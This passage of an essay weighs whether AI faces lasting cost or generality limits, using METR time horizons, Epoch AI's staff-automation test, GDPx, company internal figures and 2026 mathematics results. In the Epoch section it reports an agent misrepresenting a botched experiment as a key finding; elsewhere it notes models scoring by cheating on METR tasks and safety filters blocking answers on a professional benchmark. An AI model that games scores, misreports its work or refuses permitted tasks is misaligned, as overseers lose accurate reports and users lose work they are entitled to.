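The claim that cheaper compute barely helps is therefore less secure than it first appears. On METR's curve, a tenfold price cut makes tasks 16 times as long worth automating. All these curves give a 50% success rate at the time horizon and differ most on tasks many times longer, where successes are rare and the evidence is weakest. METR chose its curve to estimate the horizon, so its predictions for a task 260 times as long deserve little trust.

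### Checking and partial progress

All of these limits assume that the employer notices every failure free of charge. That is nearly true if a program can test the result. If a person has to read it, checking adds to the cost of every attempt. Let checking take a fraction *a* of the time the task itself would take. In the half-life model the limit becomes

*L* < *h* × log₂(*w* / (*c* + *a* × *w*))

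If checking takes 10% of the task's length, the limit for the $10 agent falls from 3.6 to 2.4 times *h*. Cutting the agent's cost to $1 raises the limit to 3.2 times *h*, and making the agent free raises it only to 3.3. The wage doesn't affect the limit for a free agent, because a better-paid worker also costs more as a checker. If checking takes 80% of the task's length, even a free agent is worth using only on tasks up to about a third of its time horizon.

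Unnoticed failures can be worse. Suppose a one-hour job costs $10 with an agent and $120 with a person, and an undetected mistake costs $2,000 to fix. If the agent makes such a mistake 10% of the time and the person 1% of the time, the agent's expected cost is $210 and the person's is $140. The agent's fee is less than a twentieth of its total cost, so a lower fee would hardly help. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article calls this total cost "the price of trust" and expects it to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

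Assuming that failed attempts leave nothing useful overstates the cost of AI. If an employer can divide a job into parts and check each one before starting the next, a mistake ruins only one part. In the table above, a 16-hour job cost $40,960 with an agent whose horizon was two hours. Divided into eight two-hour parts, the same job costs 8 × $40, or $320, compared with $1,920 for a person. If checking each attempt at a part costs $24, the total rises to $704. Cost now increases in proportion to length, so length alone no longer makes a job too expensive for AI. A person can also finish a partly successful attempt, which might take far less time than starting again.

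Dividing a task creates extra work. Somebody has to decide where to divide it, describe each part and fit the results together, and an agent working on the seventh part may not know why an earlier part was done the way it was. Software with good tests is relatively easy to divide, but a strategy or the plan of a book is much harder, because it may be impossible to tell whether the first part is right until the whole is finished.

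We can't yet tell from actual prices per completed task how much these costs matter. Zhu tried to build an index from each model's price and the number of tokens it used on a standard set of tasks. On a logarithmic scale, one version rose by about 0.3 a year, another rose by 0.8, and a third fell by 0.5, but none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. The main problem was that Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, in the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to every earlier month. In a November revision, Zhu withdrew an earlier result on completed tasks for lack of evidence. Even a good index of this kind would leave out the cost of human checking.

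### Where a cost limit could still hold

If AI work has a lasting cost limit, it is most likely to be in long jobs that are hard to divide and expensive to check, and in jobs where an unnoticed mistake does great damage. Cheaper compute can't remove those costs, but AI systems that can complete longer tasks can. So can cheaper checking, perhaps by other AI systems, if employers can trust them.

People in low-paid work could also remain cheaper than AI for a while. If an agent costs $1 an hour and checking its work is free, the half-life model implies that it is cheaper than someone paid $120 an hour on tasks up to 6.9 times *h* long, but cheaper than someone paid $5 only up to 2.3 times *h*. Firms in poor countries may therefore keep people on tasks that firms in rich countries have already handed to AI. If the agent's price kept falling, this difference would gradually shrink.

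Prices might stop falling, though. Epoch AI thinks models below a certain size are probably too small to be good general agents, however well developers train them. A shortage of chips could also keep prices up, as customers bid against each other for computing time. But a halt would not undo the savings already made. If an agent costs 3% as much as a person per attempt, its price could rise tenfold and it would still cost only 30% as much.

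## How well do the gains carry over to work that no program can check?

Most of the evidence that AI is getting better and cheaper comes from tasks that a program can score. Models also train on such tasks, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can score the attempts. The method is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new scientific research direction, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Most jobs include some work like this. For example, a program can't assess whether a consultant's advice was good, even if it can check that the figures in the report add up.

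Work that no program can check is the main test of generality. If skills learned from maths and code carry over to it, AI may eventually do nearly everything. Otherwise, AI could keep breaking records in mathematics but remain unable to do a large part of the economy's work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives software documentation as an example, because it is hard to write a test for whether a manual is clear. Since training relies so much on automatic scoring, METR thought models might do better on tasks a program can mark. Benchmarks made of such tasks would then exaggerate how useful AI is in practice.

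### How METR times its tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure that depends on automatic scoring. For most of 2026, METR calculated it from the 228 software and research tasks described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR had dropped 15 tasks from the previous version and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors, or a model could get full marks by cheating. Only 31 of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

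Estimates of the models' time horizons changed when the task suite did. GPT-5's 50% time horizon rose from 138 minutes on the old suite to 214 on the new one, while the horizon of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, but the uncertainty range ran from under three hours to over twelve. The suite contained few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, so it could hardly measure more capable ones.

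On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update that added tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. The time horizon on tasks with checkable answers kept doubling about every 3.6 months, and Faisal names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models whose horizon had reached about a working week. The human times for the longest tasks are again estimates, and the update's title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

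Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as if it were exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis without that assumption, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the times for those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

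### METR's tests of judgement

METR also gave models tasks that people have to grade. The models designed evaluations, but METR's researchers found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both skills matter for automating AI research, which requires deciding what is worth measuring and whether an argument holds up.

Even so, the models seem to be improving. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, and with Faisal's report that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. One possible explanation is that a design can be competent without being useful to researchers who already have better ideas.

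A change in rating over one year, on one kind of task, is also weak evidence for a trend. Experts have to read every attempt, so results come slowly, and no one can measure a doubling in ratings such as "borderline". Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended work.

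### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

A more direct test is to give AI the work that people at a real organisation do and mark it as their manager would. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried this with his own job, and AI failed every task. He predicted that AI would no longer fail every task by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version of the test, which covers five kinds of regular work at Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to find the background information they need and use the same sort of tools as the staff. A rubric lists what good work should contain, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

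In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average. Hong and colleagues would have rejected every piece of this work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. They also warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may be meeting the easier items. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run.

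GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment is typical of how the models failed. GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models, and it set such a low limit on how much text they could write that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the other models could do. A program that checked whether the experiment ran, produced data and ended in a written conclusion might have given it full marks, but a careful researcher would have been suspicious of so many blank answers.

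The design task went wrong for a different reason. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's charts to imitate, but it packed in so much information that readers would have struggled to follow its chart. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. In general, the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at picking up an unwritten style from examples.

Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Because tasks that AI masters are removed, an average score on the remaining tasks will understate progress.

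Epoch repeated the test in November with six models, including the newly released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee, even though two of the six had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Even the most generally capable models available were therefore not good enough for the ordinary work of a research group. The retest came only a few weeks after the first test, so it shows little about the rate of improvement.

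Rubric scores can also rise a long way before AI finishes many more tasks. Suppose a task has 20 rubric items and a model meets each one independently. If it has a 65% chance of meeting each item, it meets all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. At 90% per item, it meets all 20 in 12% of attempts, and at 99%, in 82%. Going from 65% to 90% would hardly change how much work Epoch could hand over, while going from 90% to 99% would change it greatly. Real rubric items aren't independent, but the example shows why an organisation's staffing could change little during years of better scores and then change suddenly.

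### Freelance projects and expert tasks

The Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, shows the same difference between partial and complete success on paid work. In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. GPT-5 completed 1.7%, which a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article contrasts with its score of 57% to 58% on a set of tests of general mental ability. Work below professional standard accounted for about 46% of the failures, and incomplete or unusable files for about 36%. These results predate a year of rapid progress, so they are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 could do. They do show that a good exam score was once weak evidence that a model could deliver a finished project.

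*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a newer test of difficult professional work, with 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. When the research firm SemiAnalysis launched the test on 1 November, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%.

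These low scores don't mean that AI fails at four-fifths of professional work. SemiAnalysis left out fields such as government and real estate because it wanted hard tasks on which the strongest models would be worth their price. Tasks in law and finance normally earn full marks or none. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores by stopping them from answering questions in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. The rise from 12% to 19.3% in less than four weeks is at least as informative as the level, because it came from new models rather than a change in the test, and on work that specialists in each field had helped to choose.

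### What OpenAI and Google measured inside their companies

AI companies can see how well agents do on work that their employees need done. OpenAI published such figures in September and November 2026. In the November figures, agents working without help finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but only 25% of complex programming tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

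That difference suggests that automatic checking isn't all that matters. Programs can test fairly well whether inference software gives the right outputs quickly, while watching over a training run can require judgement about whether something odd is a real problem. Agents still did worse on the inference software, probably because it is large and complicated, and changing one part can upset another. So when agents do worse on a company's own work than on a benchmark, the missing checks may be only part of the reason, and messy, unfamiliar surroundings may matter too.

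Agents also needed supervision on longer jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that, in OpenAI's September figures, most successful jobs that took an agent four to eight hours had needed a person to step in at least once. People still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided when to scale up a system. But agents were clearly useful. In mid-August, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since OpenAI started counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for colleagues with technical problems because agents now dealt with most of those problems.

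Google has released less. Its figures come from the Gemini 4 Argon model card (a document about a model's abilities and safety) and are best known through an essay Naam published on 21 November.

### Naam's comparison

Naam compared the companies' internal results with the time horizons that benchmarks imply. He used each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the relationship between that index and METR's time horizon, to estimate how long a task the model should be able to complete 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI had measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Compared with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, the ratios were 111 and 114.

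Naam also estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of early September. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must have been about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. An OpenAI employee who wanted to be 80% sure that an agent would succeed had to give it a job that would take a person no more than about 12 minutes. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. He blames the way people build benchmarks, which favours tasks with a clear right answer, and does not accuse the forecasters of bad faith.

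Using an 80% success rate widens the gap but doesn't create it. OpenAI's two figures, 80% success at about 12 minutes and 46% at two to four hours, fit METR's type of curve if its slope *b* is about 0.58. The 50% horizon would then be a little over two hours. Compared with a 40-hour working week, the gap would be about 19-fold instead of 33-fold. Both figures assume that OpenAI measures task length as METR does, by how long the task would take a person.

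Because *b* is small, success falls off slowly as tasks get longer, but agents also fail surprisingly often on short tasks. An agent with a two-hour horizon and the slope of 0.86 implied by METR's early-2026 results would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 25 minutes, twice as long as at OpenAI. Much of the gap therefore comes from unreliability on simple work.

Ratios of time horizons can also exaggerate differences in ability. Fithian found that tasks taking people between two and thirty minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, and OpenAI's 12 minutes and Google's 9 both fall in that range. If the same is true of tasks inside the companies, going from 12 minutes to 30 would take little extra ability, and the internal horizon might jump suddenly after a modest improvement in reliability. The harder part of the gap, from 30 minutes to the six or seven hours that benchmarks imply,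 would be about 13-fold.

### Three replies to Naam

One of the three objections recorded in Naam's essay is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons. This objection has some force against the largest ratios. In METR's own tests, recent models have a time horizon of about a working week, presumably at 50% success. With a slope of 0.86, that implies an 80% horizon of about eight hours, less than a third of Naam's figure of 26.7 hours.

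It barely weakens the smaller ratios, however. Eight hours is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so METR's results show roughly the gap that Naam found, even without the index. Errors in the human times couldn't explain the gap either. Even if METR's horizons were 2.3 times too long, as in ErnestScribbler's worst case, the 33-fold gap would still be about 14-fold.

Others reply that Anthropic may be far ahead, so data from OpenAI and Google understate what the best AI can do at work. This can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, because those compare each company's models with predictions from the same models' benchmark results. GPT-6 Astra is also among the models that METR credits with a horizon of about a week. If horizons double every 3.6 months, closing a 33-fold gap would take a lead of about 18 months, and outside tests show nothing close to that. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models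 tied in Epoch's October test, and OpenAI's scored higher on GDPx.

Anthropic might still be getting more out of its models through better tools or habits. Nobody outside the company can check, because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's assessment. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress, and asks Anthropic to publish the same information OpenAI has published. His complaint is fair, but the missing data isn't evidence that Anthropic has already closed the gap.

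The best reply is that some of the tasks may be impossible. An employee may ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist or use a file it has no permission to open. METR removes confusing and broken tasks from its suite, but a company's ordinary work isn't screened this way. Impossible tasks have a large effect on an 80% horizon because they use up most of the 20% of failures it allows. The table uses METR's curve with a slope of 0.86 and assumes that the same share of tasks is impossible at every length.

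| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon becomes shorter by a factor of | 50% horizon becomes shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 19% | 33 | 1.7 |
| 20% or more | no 80% horizon exists | 1.8 or more |

If 19% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, that alone would produce Naam's 33-fold gap, but it wouldn't explain the results on longer tasks. At that rate, an agent with a 40-hour horizon should finish about 73% of the tasks lasting two to four hours, but OpenAI's agents finished 46%. About half of those tasks would have to be impossible to bring success down that far. That is hard to believe, because employees at a leading laboratory thought the tasks were worth assigning, though long research tasks probably do fail more often for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

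Unclear tasks shouldn't count as impossible either. A good employee who gets a confusing request asks what it means or works it out from the context, and employers pay partly for that ability. Only tasks that a capable employee would also have failed should be removed from the comparison. The objection leaves the gap in place but considerably weakens Naam's exact ratios, since removing 10% or 15% of the tasks would be enough to change them several-fold.

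### A lag or a lasting gap

One reading of this evidence is that real work is harder than benchmarks, so AI performance on it lags behind but improves along with benchmark performance. If the internal horizon grew at the same rate as the benchmark trend, a 33-fold gap would mean a lag of about 18 months. Another reading is that training on checkable tasks mostly improves checkable work, and performance on other work will lag until researchers find a different method.

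Part of the case for a lag is that early progress on a task can go unseen. The forum post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking successive generations of models to write the code for an experiment, and marking the results against 14 requirements. Early attempts were so bad that a marker could hardly have ranked them, so reinforcement learning would have had nothing to reward. Once models produced partial solutions, the same requirements were enough to separate good attempts from poor ones. The obstacle had been the quality of the attempts, and the post suggests that work such as generating research ideas may now be at the same early stage.

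The comparison is limited because the coding task had 14 requirements that defined success from the start, and nobody has a similar list for a good research idea. The example shows that a long run of failures is weak evidence of a permanent limit, but it doesn't show that success will follow.

Direct evidence of improvement is more persuasive. Within a year, models went from "clearly below the bar" to borderline at designing evaluations. Epoch AI now uses models to make a kind of chart that its staff used to make, and the best score on GDPx rose by more than half in under four weeks. These gains would be unlikely if training on maths and code did nothing for other work.

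The main evidence on the other side is Naam's claim that the gap is widening, but it covers only about four months, little more than one doubling of the benchmark horizon. The widening could also be partly due to employees giving agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which may keep the share of jobs that succeed almost unchanged. If OpenAI's figures come from whatever jobs its staff happened to assign each month, they would therefore understate progress.

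The gap between the benchmark and internal horizons could keep widening without AI progress hitting a wall. For an agent to succeed 80% of the time on a working week's task at OpenAI, its internal horizon would have to grow 200-fold from 12 minutes, or about 7.6 doublings. That would take 2.3 years at the benchmark pace of 3.6 months per doubling, 4.5 years at seven months, and nearly eight years at twelve months. In the two slower cases, the gap would keep growing as long as benchmarks stayed on trend, but agents would still do week-long jobs reliably by about the mid-2030s. The internal horizon would be evidence of a generality limit only if it stopped rising or nearly stopped.

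On balance, a lag is the better explanation for most of the work that Epoch and OpenAI tested. Agents in these tests fail largely because they are careless and have a poor grasp of their surroundings, and they fail on programming as well as on matters of taste. An expert can also see fairly quickly that a chart is cluttered or that an experiment was set up wrongly, so developers can train agents on expert judgments even where no program can mark the work.

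The evidence is weakest for decisions whose quality becomes clear only after years, such as which research programme to fund or which business to start, and there is no trend yet to extrapolate. When Baig and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 on choosing between research proposals, it did only a little better than guessing, and the researchers it was compared with were themselves only predicting which proposal was better.

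## Are there abilities that present methods cannot reach?

If AI's performance at real work merely lags behind its performance on benchmarks, the gap will close as models improve. Some researchers argue instead that present methods cannot produce certain abilities, however far developers take them. Developers now train a large neural network on human text, refine it with reinforcement learning, freeze its weights, and give it tools and time to reason. Critics doubt that this can produce a system that learns on the job, forms new concepts, handles physical objects skilfully, or knows what people learn only through experience.

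### Google DeepMind's list of bottlenecks

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list seven things that could slow or stop AI progress once AI has reached human level. They describe ASI, or artificial superintelligence, as a system that outperforms large groups of experts at nearly everything. They call the importance of each bottleneck an open research question, but give a tentative view on most of them.

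| Bottleneck | What could go wrong | Their view |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good training data runs out | Could slow progress, but AI-generated data and simulations may prevent a halt |
| Money and resources | Investment, chips and energy can't keep growing | Major if progress depends only on scale, perhaps marginal if better methods drive it |
| Neural networks | Large trained networks can't reach human level | Present methods may evolve past this, though some flaws could require major changes |
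| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Perhaps only a minor friction, because AI can do research too |
| Abstraction | Models trained on human concepts can't form their own | Could hold a single system near human level, though large groups of them might go further |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability above human level quickly enough | A serious possibility, with no solution yet |
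| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, public anger or new laws hold AI back | Plausible, but competition between countries may override it |

The list covers bottlenecks to progress beyond human level, so a bottleneck on it could be real and still protect few jobs. Genewein and colleagues use "human level" to mean roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. If AI stopped at that level because it couldn't form new concepts, people who do form them would still have work, but they are a small part of the workforce.

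Genewein and colleagues also report fairly broad agreement that present methods can't reach even human level without additions. The missing abilities include better memory, learning that continues after training, and making sound decisions in changing surroundings. They expect developers to add these to existing systems without starting again, but they can't rule out that a deeper flaw will appear.

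### Learning on the job

Suppose an agent spends Monday working out how a client wants expenses sorted. Its weights don't change, so on Tuesday it has to work out the rule again unless it wrote the rule down. A new employee remembers what they learn, and may be far more valuable after a year than on the first day. Training the model a little more each night is hard because new learning can overwrite old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

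Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival laboratory, made a related argument in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and that the goal should be a system that can learn any job, as a bright teenager can, rather than one that already knows every job. This was a change of emphasis for Sutskever, who had been one of the main champions of scaling. He expected a system that learns like a person within 5 to 20 years, so he was not predicting a permanent limit.

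One reply is that notes can substitute for much of memory. Genewein and colleagues point out that people became more capable over recent history mainly by accumulating books and tools, while their brains hardly changed. An agent can likewise save a procedure and look it up later. Copying gives AI a further advantage over human apprentices, who each have to start from the beginning. If 1,000 copies of an agent each work for six months, they gather 500 years of experience in total, and the developer can train the next model on all of it, provided customers agree to share their data.

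Notes work best for knowledge that somebody can put into words. Consistent with this, when Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work, models were worse at picking up an unwritten house style than at clearly defined tasks. Developers could in principle keep updating a model's weights as it works. But it is unclear how much it would cost to maintain a separate, constantly updated model for each employer, or how anyone would notice that an update had damaged an old skill. These problems are reasons to expect a cost limit for some years, more than a generality limit.

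### Forming new concepts

Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, proposed what the report calls the abstraction barrier. Models learn from human writing, in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. In Lerchner's view, computation can rearrange those concepts but can't discover basic new ones, because that takes a being with experiences who can connect symbols to physical reality. The report illustrates this with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, where the text contains only the science known before Newton. It seems very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity.

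That is probably true, but no person could have done it either. Physicists needed two more centuries of mathematics and measurements, and the imaginary model can't make measurements. A fairer test would be to give the model the same instruments and see whether it needed more time than a scientific community did.

Two critics hold narrower versions of the argument. François Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to pick up new skills efficiently, and he designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles on which memorised knowledge should not help. He had doubted that language models could solve them. After OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% in December 2024, he accepted that it was adapting to new problems, though he denied that this made it generally intelligent. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable on unfamiliar cases and also need explicit symbols and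 rules. In 2025 he cited reasoning models' growing use of code as support. If Marcus is right, the limit applies to networks used alone, and employers have no reason to use them that way.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics offers the best test so far, because experts can say whether a proof needed a new idea. In August a research version of Anthropic's model wrote a paper, credited to Claude, on the function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces the record of a key step. One copy of Claude gave another an idea to develop. Over three and a half hours the second copy found that the idea did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed a "new real idea" and that the result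 seemed to supply one. Anthropic more modestly described the work as extending the reach of mathematicians' own ideas.

On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the argument over credit that followed, and quotes the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster calling the solution "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. This result is weaker evidence of a new concept, because the proof adds a smooth outside force to the fluid, an approach that human mathematicians had already introduced. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced a stronger solution, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

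On the same day, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why the proof is, for practical purposes, certain to be correct. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it.

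It is less clear who had the ideas. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge started in a simpler setting, then steered the search to another where two ideas might combine, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that the work took months of expert guidance, whereas most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. It also cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

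A defender of the abstraction barrier could call that recombination on a vast scale. But so is much of human mathematics, and nobody can yet say whether the proof also contains a new concept. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to give people understanding. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it doesn't bear on what AI can do, since an engineer can use a correct answer that nobody understands.

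These results refute the claim that AI can only repeat what it has read. They don't refute Lerchner's narrower claim, because the models started with every concept in the mathematical literature and never had to extract one from raw observation. But they make his claim matter less for employment. If recombining known ideas can settle the Riemann hypothesis, it may also be enough for much of what employers value as originality.

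### From proof to other fields

In *Math 2.0* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao gives three reasons why mathematics suited AI so well: anyone can check a proof objectively, the whole task can take place on a computer, and there is a large, high-quality literature to learn from. He says AI performs poorly on tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or have little data. Even within mathematics, most frontier problems remain unsolved however much computation people use.

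Programming with good tests shares all three advantages, and drug discovery shares some of them. A chemist has plenty of literature and a fairly objective test, but the test must be run in a laboratory. Deciding which products a company should launch has none of the three. The mathematics of 2026 is therefore strong evidence about programming with good tests, but weak evidence about product decisions.

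Genewein and colleagues call the need for physical tests the embodied bottleneck. AI can propose a new law of nature in seconds, but somebody still has to run the experiment, and AI doesn't make the chemicals react faster. Ding and Wang (2026) argue in *Grounded Scaling* that the shortage of data, the abstraction barrier and the embodied bottleneck are the same problem, a lack of trustworthy signals from the real world. Unreliable environments also make long tasks more likely to fail. If each step in a six-step purchase has a 0.9 probability of giving a correct result, the whole purchase succeeds 53% of the time (0.9^6). If the probability is 0.8, it succeeds only 26% of the time.

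Their formula assumes that the agent never retries. If it notices each failure and retries once, and the second attempt is independent of the first, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole chain 94%. Ding and Wang work for Alibaba, and they favour commercial marketplaces as the source of real-world signals, so their remedy suits their employer. Their diagnosis is still useful, because it turns a philosophical question about concepts into a practical one about how quickly AI can get its ideas tested.

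### Physical skill

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to start a company, has long maintained that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence. He wants to build "world models", which learn from video to predict what will happen in a scene. His best-known argument compares the data a child sees with the text a language model is trained on. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, and the child has used it to learn tasks such as pouring a drink.

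The calculation supports LeCun's view that text leaves a lot out, but it doesn't point to a permanent limit, because cameras are cheap. In one day, 1,000 cars driving 16 hours each can record about as many hours of video as a four-year-old has spent awake. Data on touch and movement is harder to collect, because there is no existing collection of robot data comparable to the internet.

Driverless cars show that AI can handle at least one demanding physical job. Waymo's researchers found that over the 56.7 million miles its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel by January 2025, they had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in the same cities. This is the company's own study, and it covers only places where Waymo had chosen to operate, with remote staff to advise the cars when they got stuck. Still, a car can evidently drive this safely without all of the human common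 sense that critics used to say driving needed. The cars did need far more practice than a teenager, who learns to drive in a few dozen hours. That makes development expensive, but the developer pays for it once and can then copy the skill to every new car.

Housework is harder than driving in one respect, because it consists almost entirely of handling objects, many of them soft, slippery or breakable. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported in November 2025 that its robots could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. Letting them learn from their own attempts more than doubled the amount they got done on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures. By autumn 2026, Skild's model had reached 66% on unfamiliar tasks after seeing them on video.

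These figures are impressive for research but too low for housework. If tidying a kitchen takes ten such tasks and the robot succeeds at each 66% of the time, it completes all ten in under 2% of attempts. At 99%, it would complete them about 90% of the time. Robots in 2026 were far less reliable than that. But they were learning skills that nobody had programmed and applying some of them to new tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a limit in principle, though it doesn't show how soon a robot will be cheaper than a cleaner.

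### Experience that no text contains

*The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) makes the most precise case for a permanent limit. Wong, an economist at the University of Hong Kong, divides skill into two kinds. People and AI can both learn the first kind from records. The second kind, such as a teacher's sense that a pupil has stopped listening, comes from living through situations in a body and with something at stake. Records contain the results of this skill, such as the teacher's notes, but not the experience that produced them, so Wong assumes that AI has none of the second kind.

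In the model, tasks differ in how easily one kind of skill can replace the other. Where they are poor substitutes, a typical case of the standard formula is

output = 1 / (*a*/*F* + (1 − *a*)/*R*)

where *F* is first-hand skill, *R* is skill learned from records, and *a* is the weight of first-hand skill in the task. If *a* is 0.2 and a person has one unit of each skill, the person produces one unit. An AI with 1,000 units of *R* and no *F* produces nothing. Cheaper compute raises *R* but leaves *F* at zero, so these tasks stay human for good. Wong adds that as AI takes over other work, spending shifts towards such tasks and pay for first-hand skill rises.

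The result depends on the AI having zero units of *F*. If the AI has 0.2 units, a fifth of what the person has, it produces almost exactly as much as the person. Wong says the claim is about data, not consciousness. If so, new kinds of data can weaken it. A camera can record a patient's posture, a surgical robot can measure pressure, and later events show which reading of the patient was right. If an AI can learn to predict what the patient needs, it doesn't have to feel what a nurse feels.

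Wong's evidence doesn't establish the zero either. IKEA's chatbot was resolving 47% of customer enquiries within two years of its launch in 2021, and the company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior designers, who brought in about €1.3 billion. In a 2023 experiment, consultants who used GPT-4 on a task that required combining an interview with company data were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than those who worked without it. Both cases involved AI that is now several generations old. Wong also scored 746 occupations for how much they involve caring for, persuading and working with people. After he adjusted for each job's mental complexity, these scores had little connection with the usual measures of exposure to AI. That is a fair criticism of those measures, which rate nurses and office clerks as similarly exposed, but it is little evidence of whether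 AI could learn the nurse's part of the work.

Some patients will want a human nurse anyway, but then the customer's preference protects the job and no gap in AI's ability is necessary.

### What physics and computation rule out

Some limits are certain. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, a bound the physicist Rolf Landauer derived. An H100 chip draws 700 watts and performs about 10^15 operations a second, so each operation takes about 7 × 10^−13 joules, or about 240 million times the bound for one bit. Even if every operation had to erase 1,000 bits, the chip would use over 200,000 times the minimum energy.

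The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Restrepo cites estimates that it performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, which would make it 350 to 35,000 times as efficient as the chip. Those estimates are crude, but the brain shows that human ability is physically possible on very little power. Nerve signals also travel at no more than about 100 metres a second, millions of times slower than light.

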